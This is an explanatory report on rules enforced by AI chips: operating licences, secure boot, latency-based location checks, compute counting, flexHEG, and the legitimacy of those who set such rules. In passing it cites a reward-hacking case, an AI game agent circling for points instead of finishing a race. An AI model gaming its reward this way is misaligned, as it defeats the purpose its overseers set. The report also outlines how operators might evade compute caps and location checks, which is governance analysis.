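# Rules enforced by AI chips: who may make and change them, and how stale or captured rules are found

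## What is a rule enforced by an AI chip?

AI chips are the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. Each has built-in software and security circuits that engineers can use to make the chip report its location, block certain computations, or stop working when a permission expires. A hardware-enforced rule is a restriction or reporting duty that the chip or its built-in software carries out whether or not the operator agrees. The operator is whoever owns or runs the chip, usually a cloud company or an AI developer. A chip's ruleset is all the rules it applies at a given time.

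Governments and researchers took an interest in such rules because the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are hard to control. Anyone can copy them, whereas chips are physical objects that few companies can make. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them would leave nearly all other computing unaffected. A rule built into a chip also stays with it after it is sold. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips since October 2022, but export controls depend on somebody being able to check who is using a chip after its sale, and for what. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the controls themselves provide no way to do this.

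### From decision to chip

One simple rule is that a chip may run only while it holds a current permission from a regulator. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out how existing chips could apply it. His scheme is only a design, but it shows each step between the regulator's decision and its effect on the chip.

A rule-maker, meaning the person or body that decides what a rule says, must first settle details that a statute might leave vague, such as what counts as use and how much use one permission allows. Petrie measures use in clock cycles, the ticks of a chip's internal clock, because they track running time closely and every AI chip can count them.

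Engineers then translate the decision into firmware, the low-level code that runs on the device and manages its basic functions. This narrows the rule, because a chip can measure only some aspects of its own use. For example, the code counts clock ticks even when the government's concern is smuggling or dangerous AI models.

The chip must also distinguish genuine firmware from a copy that the operator has edited. The manufacturer therefore signs the firmware with a signing key, a secret number used to calculate a signature for a particular file. Any device can use the matching public key to check the signature, but not to produce one. An approver is a party whose signature counts towards accepting a rule change. The approver need not be the rule-maker, and in this case a government decides the rule and a manufacturer signs the firmware. Under some proposals, chips would instead accept a change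 only if, for example, five of seven named parties signed it.

When the chip powers up, a procedure called secure boot checks the signatures on its firmware. *ASSURED* (2018), a paper on software updates for small devices, explains that each stage of start-up verifies the signature on the next stage before launching it. The first stage is code that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the hardware. Edited firmware fails the check and does not run.

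A signature check alone does not stop an operator from escaping the rule by reinstalling last year's firmware, which predates the rule but also carries a genuine signature. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter in secure memory that can only go up. The chip will not start firmware whose version number is below the counter. Petrie proposes that the factory raise the counter on new chips and that owners be asked to raise it on chips already sold. Until the counter is raised, a chip will still run older signed versions, including any with a known security hole.

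A regulator can use attestation to check whether owners have complied. The chip gathers facts about itself, such as its firmware version, and signs them with its own private key. Anyone who holds the matching public key can check the report. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, already uses this technique. According to the Vietnamese news report *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* from CafeF, every Nvidia data-centre chip leaves the factory with a digital certificate, which the company's tracking software uses to sign measurements such as power draw and network delay before sending them to Nvidia's servers.

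With the new firmware running, the chip looks in its memory for an operating licence: a signed, expiring permission without which it slows down or stops. In Petrie's design the licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a number of clock cycles. His example grants 10^15 of them, which would last about a week on a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip checks four things:

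- that the licence names this chip;
- that its serial number is higher than any the chip has used before;
- that the allowance is a reasonable number (a negative one is not);
- that the signature matches the regulator's public key.

If all four conditions hold, the chip records the licence's serial number, so that nobody can use the same licence twice, and adds the allowance to its meter. It then works normally until the meter reaches zero, when it halts and checks for another licence.

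The operator of a licensed chip notices little of this beyond some reporting and the loss of any unused allowance when the chip powers off. An unlicensed chip returns an error message instead of computing. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the licence can arrive by any channel; Petrie suggests that, in the simplest version, owners could apply by email. To shut a chip down, a regulator stops issuing licences for it.

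In the example, the regulator's key signs licences and the manufacturer's key signs firmware, but the firmware contains the public key that the chip uses to recognise the regulator. Whoever can sign firmware can therefore replace that public key or remove the licence check. This gives the manufacturer more control over the chip than the regulator has, even if the law puts the regulator above the manufacturer. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design that avoids this weakness by wiring the public keys permanently into thousands of small circuits across the chip. However, no update can then replace the key of a regulator that a legislature has abolished, and if an attacker destroyed every copy of the licence-signing key, the chips would stop working permanently.

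### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Reporting a chip's location is very different from switching the chip off, even if both run on the same signed firmware. Ansari sorts twenty mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring means finding out what chips are doing, and much of it needs no new hardware because cloud companies already record chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing and maintenance.

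Verification means the operator proves a claim to somebody else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who proves that a model took less than a stated amount of computation to train, without disclosing the exact figure or the method. The operator may refuse to supply the proof. A government can punish refusal with a fine or the loss of an export permit, but the chip keeps running in the meantime.

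In this report, enforcement means that the chip itself blocks the forbidden use. Ansari's definition is broader and includes penalties such as fines. Courts or agencies impose those, and the narrower definition keeps their role separate from the chip's.

The difference between verifying a rule and enforcing it is clearest when the rule changes. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that voluntary updates are enough for verification, because each attestation identifies the set of guarantees it covers, so a verifier can see when an operator is still using the old ones. Voluntary updates don't work for enforcement, because an operator who dislikes the new rule can decline to install it. They propose an operating licence that names a minimum firmware version. A chip stops working if its firmware is older than that or if it has gone too long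 without a licence. If licences last three months, an operator can ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences let the rule-maker enforce changes sooner but make more work for the operator.

An enforced rule tends to need an off-switch if its makers want to keep it current. Petrie and colleagues call expiring permission the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because a chip's owner controls what reaches the chip and could block any "stop" signal. With expiring permission, the chip shuts off unless somebody renews the permission. Even operators who obey every rule then depend on the issuing authority to keep its keys safe and its offices staffed, and their machines stop if it fails to.

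This is why it matters more who has authority over enforcement than over the other two functions. When a verification proof fails, at least one person must decide whether to impose a sanction, and the operator can object before it takes effect, whereas an enforced rule imposes the sanction first. Petrie and colleagues concede that whoever sets the rules could "very cheaply exert great power" over how people use the devices. The form of the rule also matters, because a general ruleset applies to every chip, while a licence lets its issuer single out one operator, for good or bad reasons.

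The same paper argues that chips configured only for verification would give states no coercive power that they lack today. That seems slightly overstated, because governments have little reason to demand proof that nobody can give, and easy proof would make new demands practical. Still, an operator can contest a demand while its chips keep running. The paper also describes a middle path called a binding commitment, in which an operator voluntarily has its own chips enforce a rule for a fixed time and cannot lift it early.

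### FlexHEG: a proposal for updatable rules

The most developed plan for putting all of this into one device is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. David "davidad" Dalrymple originated the concept, and ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned the three-part 2025 study that describes it. The plan has two main components.

The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions that pass in and out, encrypt and sign what leaves, and check whether the chip's use follows a set of rules. In the enforcing configuration, it can also block the chip. Its designers want it to be open source so that rival governments can inspect it for hidden functions.

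The secure enclosure is a protective casing around both the AI chip and the guarantee processor. If somebody tries to open it, sensors trigger a response that wipes the secret keys and, optionally, ruins the chip, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and Aarne think that verification only requires tampering to leave traces an inspector would find. Enforcing a rule about future use requires an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker can get round the rule. The tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. A rule-maker could therefore withhold licences from a chip but could not use the tamper response to destroy it.

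The guarantees are called "flexible" because their rules can be changed. A new ruleset would arrive as signed firmware, and the guarantee processor could block the chip unless the operator installed an update at regular intervals, for example every three months. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the study, describes updates that each carry their own expiry date. Some versions include a baseline ruleset that always permits some computation, even after the current ruleset has expired. The chip can also be configured to control who may change the rules, and Petrie and colleagues allow for anything from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states.

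FlexHEG remains a proposal. The one prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures a chip's power use. They wanted systems ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, but they estimate that fully integrated hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace ordinary chips in frontier AI development, counting from the day a manufacturer starts work. They also think nation-state attackers could probably break the best enclosures available today. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

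### What exists in late 2026

The technical components for chip-enforced rules exist, but the regulatory system that would use them mostly does not. Nvidia's product brief for its H100 chip, which Petrie quotes, lists secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation (cancelling a compromised key). Attestation works on current chips. Location checks are also in use, and on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to run its tracking software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). These checks monitor and verify. The nearest precedent for a chip that enforces a rule is a commercial one, Nvidia's 2021 restrictions on cryptocurrency mining, which had to distinguish one type of workload from another. Government operating licences for AI chips, tamper-resistant meters, joint approval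 of rule changes and flexHEG itself are still designs. In April 2026, Ansari placed hardware-embedded enforcement among the least mature mechanisms and cited an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely enough.

### A valid signature and an entitled signer

The designs specify precisely how a chip checks a signature but give almost no detail on whose signature it should be. Petrie and Aarne print the full checking routine for a rule change. It computes a fingerprint of the new firmware, ignores duplicate signatures and those from parties not on its list, tests the rest against the stored public keys, and returns "true" once it has counted enough valid signatures. The routine does not check for a statute, a mandate or a reason. Petrie's paper on off-switches does not cover how anyone decides on authorisation, which it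 treats as out of scope. His earlier paper does not specify the regulator either, except that it should probably not be the chip manufacturer, which would have a conflict of interest.

*Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) concludes that whoever holds the trusted licence-signing key is the governance authority. This correctly describes who has power, but it doesn't establish that the holder has any right to it. A thief with a stolen key can issue licences that every chip will accept. If a court strikes down a rule, every chip will keep applying it until somebody with a key signs a change or the ruleset expires. A chip can instantly check whether the signature on a rule is valid, but it can't determine whether the signer was entitled to sign.

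## What can a chip enforce, and what can it not?

A chip can enforce a rule only on things it can measure, so anyone who writes a rule for chips has to choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about. A government that wants to keep AI chips away from a rival's military might restrict where the chips may run, and one that worries about dangerous models might limit the computation used to train them. How well such a rule works depends on how accurately the chip can measure the proxy and how closely the proxy tracks the rule's purpose.

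### Measuring location

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate a chip, because the signals often don't reach inside data centres and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the cost of faking them at about $200. It recommends instead timing the chip's replies to a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. The server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server measures the round-trip time.

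The speed of light limits how far away the chip can be. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an engineer at the chip company Rambus puts the speed of internet signals at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or roughly 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

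Suppose an exporter has declared that a chip is in Malaysia, and a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur receives a valid reply after 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 500 km of the server. Mainland China is about 2,000 km away at its nearest point, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds, and the regulator can rule out that location. Singapore is only about 300 km from Kuala Lumpur, so the reply can't show whether the chip is in Malaysia or Singapore.

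A fast reply proves that the chip is near, because operators can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A reply after 20 milliseconds, however, might come from a chip in China or from one in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. IAPS therefore considers it easier to show that a chip is outside a restricted country than to locate a chip that could be anywhere, for which it expects a precision of roughly 10 to 1,000 km.

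More landmarks help, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested this on a cloud machine, using 11 data-centre locations around the world as decoys. The measurements were consistent with the true site and ruled out nine of the decoys, but not the other two. One of the 169 landmark probes that responded appeared to reply faster than physics allows because its operator had registered it in the wrong place, so a regulator would also have to check where its landmarks are.

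A location rule also needs a maximum permitted reply delay. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes locating chips over mobile networks, says the limit must exceed the slowest reply from a compliant chip. Each extra millisecond lets a smuggler relay messages over about 100 km more cable to a chip elsewhere. Some compliant chips will still miss the limit occasionally. If a single failure erased a chip's keys, the rule would disable law-abiding owners' machines, so *5G CATS* would suspend the chip until it next passes. IAPS calls a shutdown based on location "region locking" and compares it with printer cartridges that work only in one part of the world.

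The check locates the signing key rather than the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that somebody with physical access might extract the key and use it to sign replies from Malaysia while the chip runs elsewhere. They propose identifying the chip by physical quirks of its hardware, but this method has been tested only on a small scale so far. The check is also of little use while a chip sits in a crate. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, still rate it highly effective, and they suggest sending inspectors when a result looks odd. Inspectors may miss fakes that the check could catch, because a dummy server cannot sign a reply. The paper describes a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors alleged that smugglers had filled a site with non-working replica servers carrying copied serial numbers.

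### Counting the computation behind a model

Regulators often use the amount of computation in a training run to estimate roughly how capable the model will be. A chip can count its own operations fairly easily. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 already has suitable counters, although its designers built them for debugging and not to withstand tampering. But a large model trains on thousands of chips at once, and each does only a small part of the work. Each chip therefore needs a count of the work done by the others, with nothing counted twice.

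Petrie and Aarne sketch a way for flexHEG's guarantee processors to do this. It would work as follows:

1. Each chip powers off to clear its memory. When it restarts, its guarantee processor creates a new session number and sets that session's count to zero.
2. As the chip works, the processor adds its operations to the count.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches its whole log, which has a separate entry for every chip whose work could have influenced the data.
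4. The receiving processor adds any chips that are missing from its own log. Where both logs list the same chip, it keeps the higher count.

In their example, chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. Chip B performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. The true total is 3,000, but a single running total would give 5,000:

| Step | Single running total | Separate count for each chip |
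|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A records 2,000 | A's log: A 2,000 |
| B receives A's data and performs 1,000 | B records 3,000 | B's log: A 2,000; B 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | A adds 3,000 to its own 2,000 and records 5,000 | A's log: A 2,000; B 1,000; total 3,000 |

The running total goes wrong because B's report includes 2,000 of A's own operations, and A has no way to separate them. Keeping the higher count works because a chip's count never falls, so the higher figure is always more recent. If A performed another 500 operations and sent more data, B would replace A's 2,000 with 2,500 instead of adding the two. A log covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes that AI chips routinely exchange.

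Data from outside the system is harder to deal with. A developer could stop just below the limit, save the half-trained model, restart the chips and load the model back in as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could confirm where the data came from, or that the chips could refuse unexplained data until it was a certain age. They calculate that with a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter freely as long as the log recorded the total.

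Even an accurate count is an imperfect guide to danger. Ansari describes how a developer could train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller "student" model that stays under the threshold. The distributed log could close this gap, because the teacher's outputs would carry its count. But a small, harmless model that learned from a few paragraphs of machine-written text would also inherit the full count of the model that wrote them. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, can add dangerous abilities with less than 1% of the original computation, so it barely raises the count.

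### Purposes that a chip cannot measure

Some rules depend on facts that aren't in the computation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that malice usually lies in what somebody does with a result. Its example is a model that searches a computer system for security holes. The owner might run the search to repair them and a criminal to break in, but the chip would perform the same operations for both. A trusted outsider could tell the chip which case applied, but the paper points out that this would give the outsider considerable power over everyone's computing.

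A rule of "no weapons research" has this problem. The paper suggests substitutes, such as blocking especially risky types of biological data or allowing only approved models with built-in safeguards. But a vaccine laboratory might need the blocked data, and a weapons programme might manage without it.

Software could instead look for suspicious patterns of use. Ansari reports that classifiers, programs that sort activity into categories, have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy on cooperative cloud systems. Nobody has systematically tested them against users who disguise their work, and telling work on a weapon from work on a medicine is presumably much harder than telling AI training from other computing. Petrie and Aarne write that a determined violator could keep adjusting a forbidden program until the classifier allowed it. Keeping the classifier secret would make this harder, but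 governments are unlikely to accept a secret test in a treaty. A company that the classifier blocked by mistake might have to reveal confidential work to clear itself. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the company could instead show the classifier making the same mistake on a harmless program.

"No training without a safety test" is easier to enforce, because flexHEG could confirm that a particular test ran on a particular model and gave a particular score. But the rule can't go onto a chip as written, since there is no model to test until some training has happened. An engineer might have the chips pause after a set number of operations and wait for a signed confirmation that the model has passed. Somebody must also choose the test, and the chip would enforce a pass even if the test was bad. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concedes that "safety"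 is a vague idea that researchers would have to define technically, and that a test running wholly on the chip would have to be automatic and hard to cheat.

The same paper proposes requiring developers to use a minimum amount of computation to supervise each model they deploy. Chips could measure that amount fairly well, but a developer could meet the requirement with supervision that achieves nothing.

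### Purpose, written rule and enforced rule

Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI call this general problem governance misspecification. Their paper, *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, borrows the idea from AI research. In a well-known example, OpenAI researchers wanted a program to win boat races in a video game but rewarded it for scoring points. It learned to drive in circles collecting points, crashed repeatedly and never finished the course.

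The article separates the purpose of a rule, its written text, and its effect once people interpret and enforce it. A rule is misspecified when its effect fails to serve its purpose. An underinclusive rule permits things that it should prevent, and an overinclusive one prevents things that it should permit. All four of the rules below would probably do both:

| Rule | Likely purpose | What the chip would enforce | Wrongly permitted | Wrongly blocked |
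|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country limit | Keep chips from a rival's military | Prompt signed replies to a landmark server | The rival rents the chip over the internet | An honest owner has a slow connection |
| Compute cap | Prevent dangerous models | A logged total below the limit | A small model is dangerous | A very large model is harmless |
| No weapons research | Prevent new weapons | No listed data or unapproved models | Weapons work uses unlisted data | Vaccine work uses listed data |
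| No training without a safety test | Prevent unsafe models | A pass on a named test before training continues | An unsafe model passes | A safe model fails |

A proxy can be useful despite such errors. The article cites an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer: a speed limit of 55 miles per hour is easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely", even though some fast driving is safe and some slow driving is not. Similarly, a country limit would miss remote users, but a chip can check it easily and the operator knows in advance what it requires.

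Other proxies have worked badly. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons "in orbit", but it soon became clear that the Soviet Union planned to exploit a loophole with missiles that would leave orbit before completing a full circuit of the Earth. In 2011, Nevada defined self-driving cars so broadly that its new law covered ordinary cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it. Proxies that work at first can also work less well as technology changes.

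When people enforce a rule, they can correct some of its errors. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, read literally, makes it a crime to share a password with a partner. Courts eventually settled on a narrower reading, but prosecutors had already charged several people under the broad one. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends that laws state their purpose so that judges can interpret them accordingly. A chip can't interpret a rule by its purpose, so it applies the same threshold to a smuggler and to an honest owner with a bad network cable. A badly drafted rule is therefore more harmful on a chip than in a statute. The less closely the chip's measurements track what the rule is meant to prevent, the stronger the case for having the chip report to a person who can decide what to do.

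### Engineers as rule-makers

A law that bans training runs above 10^26 operations leaves many decisions to the engineer who builds the rule into a chip. Petrie and Aarne list several ways to count operations, including reading the chip's counters, examining the programs it runs and estimating from its power use. Somebody also has to decide how much unexplained data may enter, how long to delay the rest and how suspicious a pattern of use must look before the chip blocks it.

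Whether a model exceeds a computing threshold depends partly on which operations are counted. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold in "integer or floating-point operations", which covers arithmetic on both whole numbers and decimals. Petrie and Aarne's design counts only floating-point operations, so a model trained partly in whole-number arithmetic might exceed the order's threshold but stay below the chip's.

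Engineers who set a chip's technical limits are in effect rule-makers, even if nobody intended it, because their choices decide who can use the chip. If an engineer raises the permitted delay in a location check from 5 to 8 milliseconds, the allowed area extends another 300 km, perhaps into a neighbouring country. Lowering it to 3 milliseconds could shut down data centres that follow the rules but have slow connections. A legislature that voted to keep chips out of a restricted country did not choose either result.

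Technical papers often separate measuring use from deciding what to allow. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), for example, proposes a way to collect evidence of what a cluster of chips has computed and leaves the choice of permitted workloads to regulation. This is a reasonable division for research, but setting a delay limit or choosing a counting method affects both what is measured and what is allowed. Petrie and Aarne allow for a separate file of adjustable values, which would at least make these decisions easier for outsiders to find.

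### Which mechanisms are ready?

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy covers seven monitoring, six verification and seven enforcement mechanisms. It rates each one as currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), requiring research and development (plausible but without a working prototype), or speculative. Some have different ratings for different versions. The enforcement ratings are:

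| Enforcement mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies refuse or suspend customers | Currently deployable |
| Export controls on chips | Currently deployable |
| Licences for large training runs | Currently deployable as a reporting duty; requires research and development if chips enforce them |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment and factories | Currently deployable for monitoring and equipment restrictions; near-term for full production controls |
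| Limits on connections between chips | Near-term outside the chip; speculative on the chip |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires research and development |
| Remote slowing or disabling of chips | Requires research and development; politically speculative |

A company or government agency does the blocking in every version that is deployable now or in the near term. Ansari rates the versions in which the chip itself would do the blocking as "requires research and development" or "speculative". Measurement is somewhat further along. Ansari rates location checks by software as near-term, although Nvidia's tracking tool already performs a version of them, and rates on-chip counting of operations as needing research.

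The ratings come from Ansari's review of published work, not from tests, and Ansari used the more cautious figure where sources disagreed. The ratings may understate how easy it is to restrict a chip whose owner isn't trying to get around the restriction. Ansari notes that Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, which resembles a proposal to cut unlicensed AI chips to 1% of their normal performance. Much of the remaining work is making such a lock withstand an owner with a laboratory and a strong motive to break it.

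Better locks also don't settle when to use them. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated ways to slow an Nvidia A100 chip by restricting its access to memory. Cutting one resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80% on some AI tasks, and the extra circuitry was negligible. In their design, a detector on the chip or a trusted authority triggers the slowdown, but they leave detecting misbehaviour to other researchers.

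## What makes an enforced rule legitimate?

Suppose a government decides that nobody may train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations and that chips should halt any run that reaches this limit. An engineer with the manufacturer's signing key would have the power to impose the limit, even if nobody had asked her to. The regulator has legal authority if a statute allows it to set the limit, even if the manufacturer refuses to sign. Legitimacy is the moral standing to impose the limit on the people it binds. A government that jails its critics can pass a valid statute without gaining that standing.

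*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. If every cloud company accepted Nvidia as the proper judge of where chips may run, Nvidia would be legitimate in the sociological sense. The companies could still be wrong, so a survey of them couldn't settle whether Nvidia has the right to rule. Their belief still matters in practice, because operators who think a rule is unjustified have more reason to look for ways around it.

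### Raz's argument, applied to a compute cap

In the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's influential account, authority is a service that helps people act on reasons they already have. One person has authority over another if the other would act on those reasons better by following that person's instructions than by deciding alone. Raz calls this test the normal justification thesis. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, illustrates it with Eboo, a doctor, and Andy, who is ill and knows nothing about medicine. Andy already has a reason to take whatever will cure him, and he is more likely to take the right medicine if he follows Eboo's instructions than if he chooses for himself. Eboo therefore has authority over Andy about medicine.

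The same argument for a compute cap would run as follows:

1. Operators already have reasons not to train a model that could cause serious harm, and the rule-maker bases the cap on those reasons.
2. Operators who judged each training run for themselves would sometimes act against those reasons.
3. They would do so less often if they treated the cap as binding.
4. On this subject, acting rightly matters more than deciding for oneself.
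5. Operators can know that the rule-maker meets these conditions.
6. Operators should therefore follow the cap instead of weighing up each run afresh.

Raz calls the requirement in the first premise the dependence thesis. It is fairly easy to meet, because a company has a moral reason not to endanger the public even if its managers don't care about that. But a government might set the cap just above the size of a favoured company's largest model, so that no rival could overtake the company. That cap would fail the requirement, because it would rest on the favoured company's interests and not on any reason its rivals have.

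Hershovitz gives several grounds on which the second and third premises could be true. One is expertise. A regulator that has seen safety tests from every developer may know more than any single developer. Another is lack of bias. In Hershovitz's example, a second doctor, Dave, is ill and knows slightly more about his illness than Eboo does, but Eboo may still judge it better because he is not emotionally involved. A developer that has already spent a billion dollars on a training run is in a position similar to Dave's.

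Coordination may be the best ground for an enforced rule's legitimacy. Raz defines a coordination problem as a situation in which most people have sufficient reason to prefer whatever most others are likely to do, such as driving on the same side of the road. A developer might be willing to stop at 10^26 operations if its rivals stopped too, but see no point in stopping alone. A cap on everyone's chips would assure each developer that the others would stop, and the regulator wouldn't need to know more than the developers. Some companies, however, would most like to continue while everyone else stops. They don't face a coordination problem in Raz's sense, so the case for binding them has to rest on the moral reasons that apply to them.

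Under Raz's test, a rule can have authority over some people and not others. A start-up without safety staff might do better by following the cap, while a laboratory that understands its own model better than the regulator does might not, unless the coordination argument applies to it. A chip applies the same cap to both. Authority can also lapse. Raz accepts that a clearly mistaken order may give its subjects no reason to follow it. If better training methods made a run of 10^25 operations as dangerous as one of 10^26 used to be, the cap would no longer serve the purpose that justified it, but the chips would still enforce it.

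The fourth and fifth premises come from Raz's later work. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* criticises the fifth, which requires people to be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Secret chip rules would have particular trouble meeting this requirement, because if the evidence for a cap of 10^26 is classified, an operator can't tell whether the cap is sound or protects a favoured company. Anyone who relies on Raz's argument therefore has a reason to publish the evidence.

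Darwall (2011) raises a deeper objection in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, arguing that the fact that someone would act better by following another person's orders is the wrong kind of reason for giving that person authority. A retired engineer might understand the dangers of training runs better than any company does. Companies would be wise to take her advice, but that wouldn't entitle her to demand their obedience. The objection seems right. Raz's premises can explain why operators should follow a good cap, but they leave open why one particular government or manufacturer should impose it.

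### The democratic objection

Hershovitz himself objects that Raz's test depends only on what a rule requires, not on how the rule-maker arrived at it. People care how governments reach decisions, even good ones, whereas patients don't much mind whether a doctor reached the right prescription by reading journals or by asking a colleague.

Suppose a closed committee of chip engineers sets a cap of 10^26 operations, and a legislature sets the same cap after public hearings. If the two caps are equally effective, Raz's test gives the same result for both. For Hershovitz, the legislature's cap has a further claim on citizens because they had a part in making it. He argues that in an ideal democracy people bind themselves through a shared procedure, much as a football team decides together which tournament to enter. He adds that experts are harder to identify in morality and politics than in medicine.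 Choosing a cap involves both morality and politics, since somebody has to decide how much medical research or economic growth to give up for a given reduction in risk. Engineers can estimate the effects of each option, but they have no special claim to make the choice.

Raz gives a partial answer in the fourth premise, which allows that people should decide some subjects for themselves even if they decide badly. A community might consider how much risk it accepts to be one of those subjects. In *The Problem of Authority* he also considers the criticism that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled, and whether consent or membership of a community could supply it.

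Either bond would be much easier to find at home than abroad. Hershovitz acknowledges that it is unclear how far a vote binds the people who voted against the result, which he calls the problem of losers. A domestic developer whose side loses can still lobby, protest and vote again, but a foreign company that runs the same chips never had a vote. The democratic objection is a good reason not to leave rules to engineers, but it also counts against a legislature that writes rules for chips in other countries.

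### Removing an option instead of giving an order

For Raz, the central problem is how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another person's. A chip that halts at 10^26 operations doesn't require operators to do this, because it halts whether or not they support the cap. One could therefore object that Raz's argument doesn't apply to chips, because a chip, like a locked door, prevents an action without ordering anyone not to take it.

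This is true of the moment when the chip stops. But most of the proposed schemes also depend on orders that an operator could refuse, such as to install firmware by a certain date, apply for a licence, or leave the enclosure closed. A law would normally also forbid larger training runs, and the chip would enforce it. Raz's question applies to both the orders and the law.

The objection is stronger when a manufacturer adds a limit without telling anyone, because then there is no order. But the manufacturer would still need to justify the limit. Hershovitz notes that Raz thinks governments must justify what they do even when they are not exercising authority, for example when they manage property. The same should hold for a company that restricts a machine after selling it. If somebody built a wall across a farmer's field, the farmer would want to know what right they had to do so, even though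 nobody had ordered him to do anything.

So the objection exposes a gap in the case for enforcement, and the rule-maker must fill it. Even if Andy ought to follow Eboo's instructions to take the pills, Eboo has no right to force them down his throat. Likewise, a government that shows operators why they should respect a cap on run size still has to show why it may make larger runs impossible.

### Standards for international bodies

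Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, expect that flexHEG would eventually need an international body to approve a trusted design, oversee production, keep a register of chip factories and data centres, and decide which chips are powerful enough to be covered. No such body exists, and the closest existing ones are organisations like the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which Buchanan and Keohane had in mind when they asked what gives an international institution the right to rule.

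Buchanan and Keohane start by rejecting some simple answers. The consent of states can't be enough, because many governments violate their own citizens' rights and have no legitimacy to pass on. Requiring every state to consent would also give tyrannies a veto. They think an institution is presumably illegitimate without the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights, but this standard leaves out everyone who lives elsewhere and does little to control officials who are many steps removed from any voter. A worldwide democratic vote would meet those objections, but no existing political structure could hold one.

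Their alternative begins with three criteria. An institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of these criteria it meets and the more fully it meets each one.

**Minimal moral acceptability** means that the institution doesn't persist in serious injustice. By serious injustice, Buchanan and Keohane mean violations of the least controversial human rights, such as the rights to physical security and subsistence. A chip authority could violate these rights if it withheld licences from a whole country and so shut down computers that hospitals or food suppliers needed.

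**Comparative benefit** means that no feasible alternative would do significantly more good without unacceptable drawbacks. Defenders of an enforced cap would have to compare it with a cap that relied on reporting and fines, which is a harder test than comparing it with no cap.

**Institutional integrity** means that an institution keeps to its own procedures and goals. Buchanan and Keohane cite the political scientist Randall Stone, who found that the IMF in the 1990s relaxed its lending standards for countries with rich and powerful patrons. Their other example is the United Nations programme that let Iraq sell oil to pay for food. More than half of the participating companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and UN bodies failed to follow their own oversight rules. A chip authority would fail similarly if it measured computation strictly in one country but quietly waived the limit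 for an ally.

Outsiders will often lack the information to judge any of this, so Buchanan and Keohane add requirements about accountability. An accountable institution has standards to meet, and somebody has the information to judge it and the power to penalize it when it fails. It also matters who can do this. They write that the World Bank was highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. A chip authority that answered only to the countries that design and make chips would have the same defect. Buchanan and Keohane therefore want institutions to give public reasons for their decisions and to let outsiders dispute the standards as well as the results.

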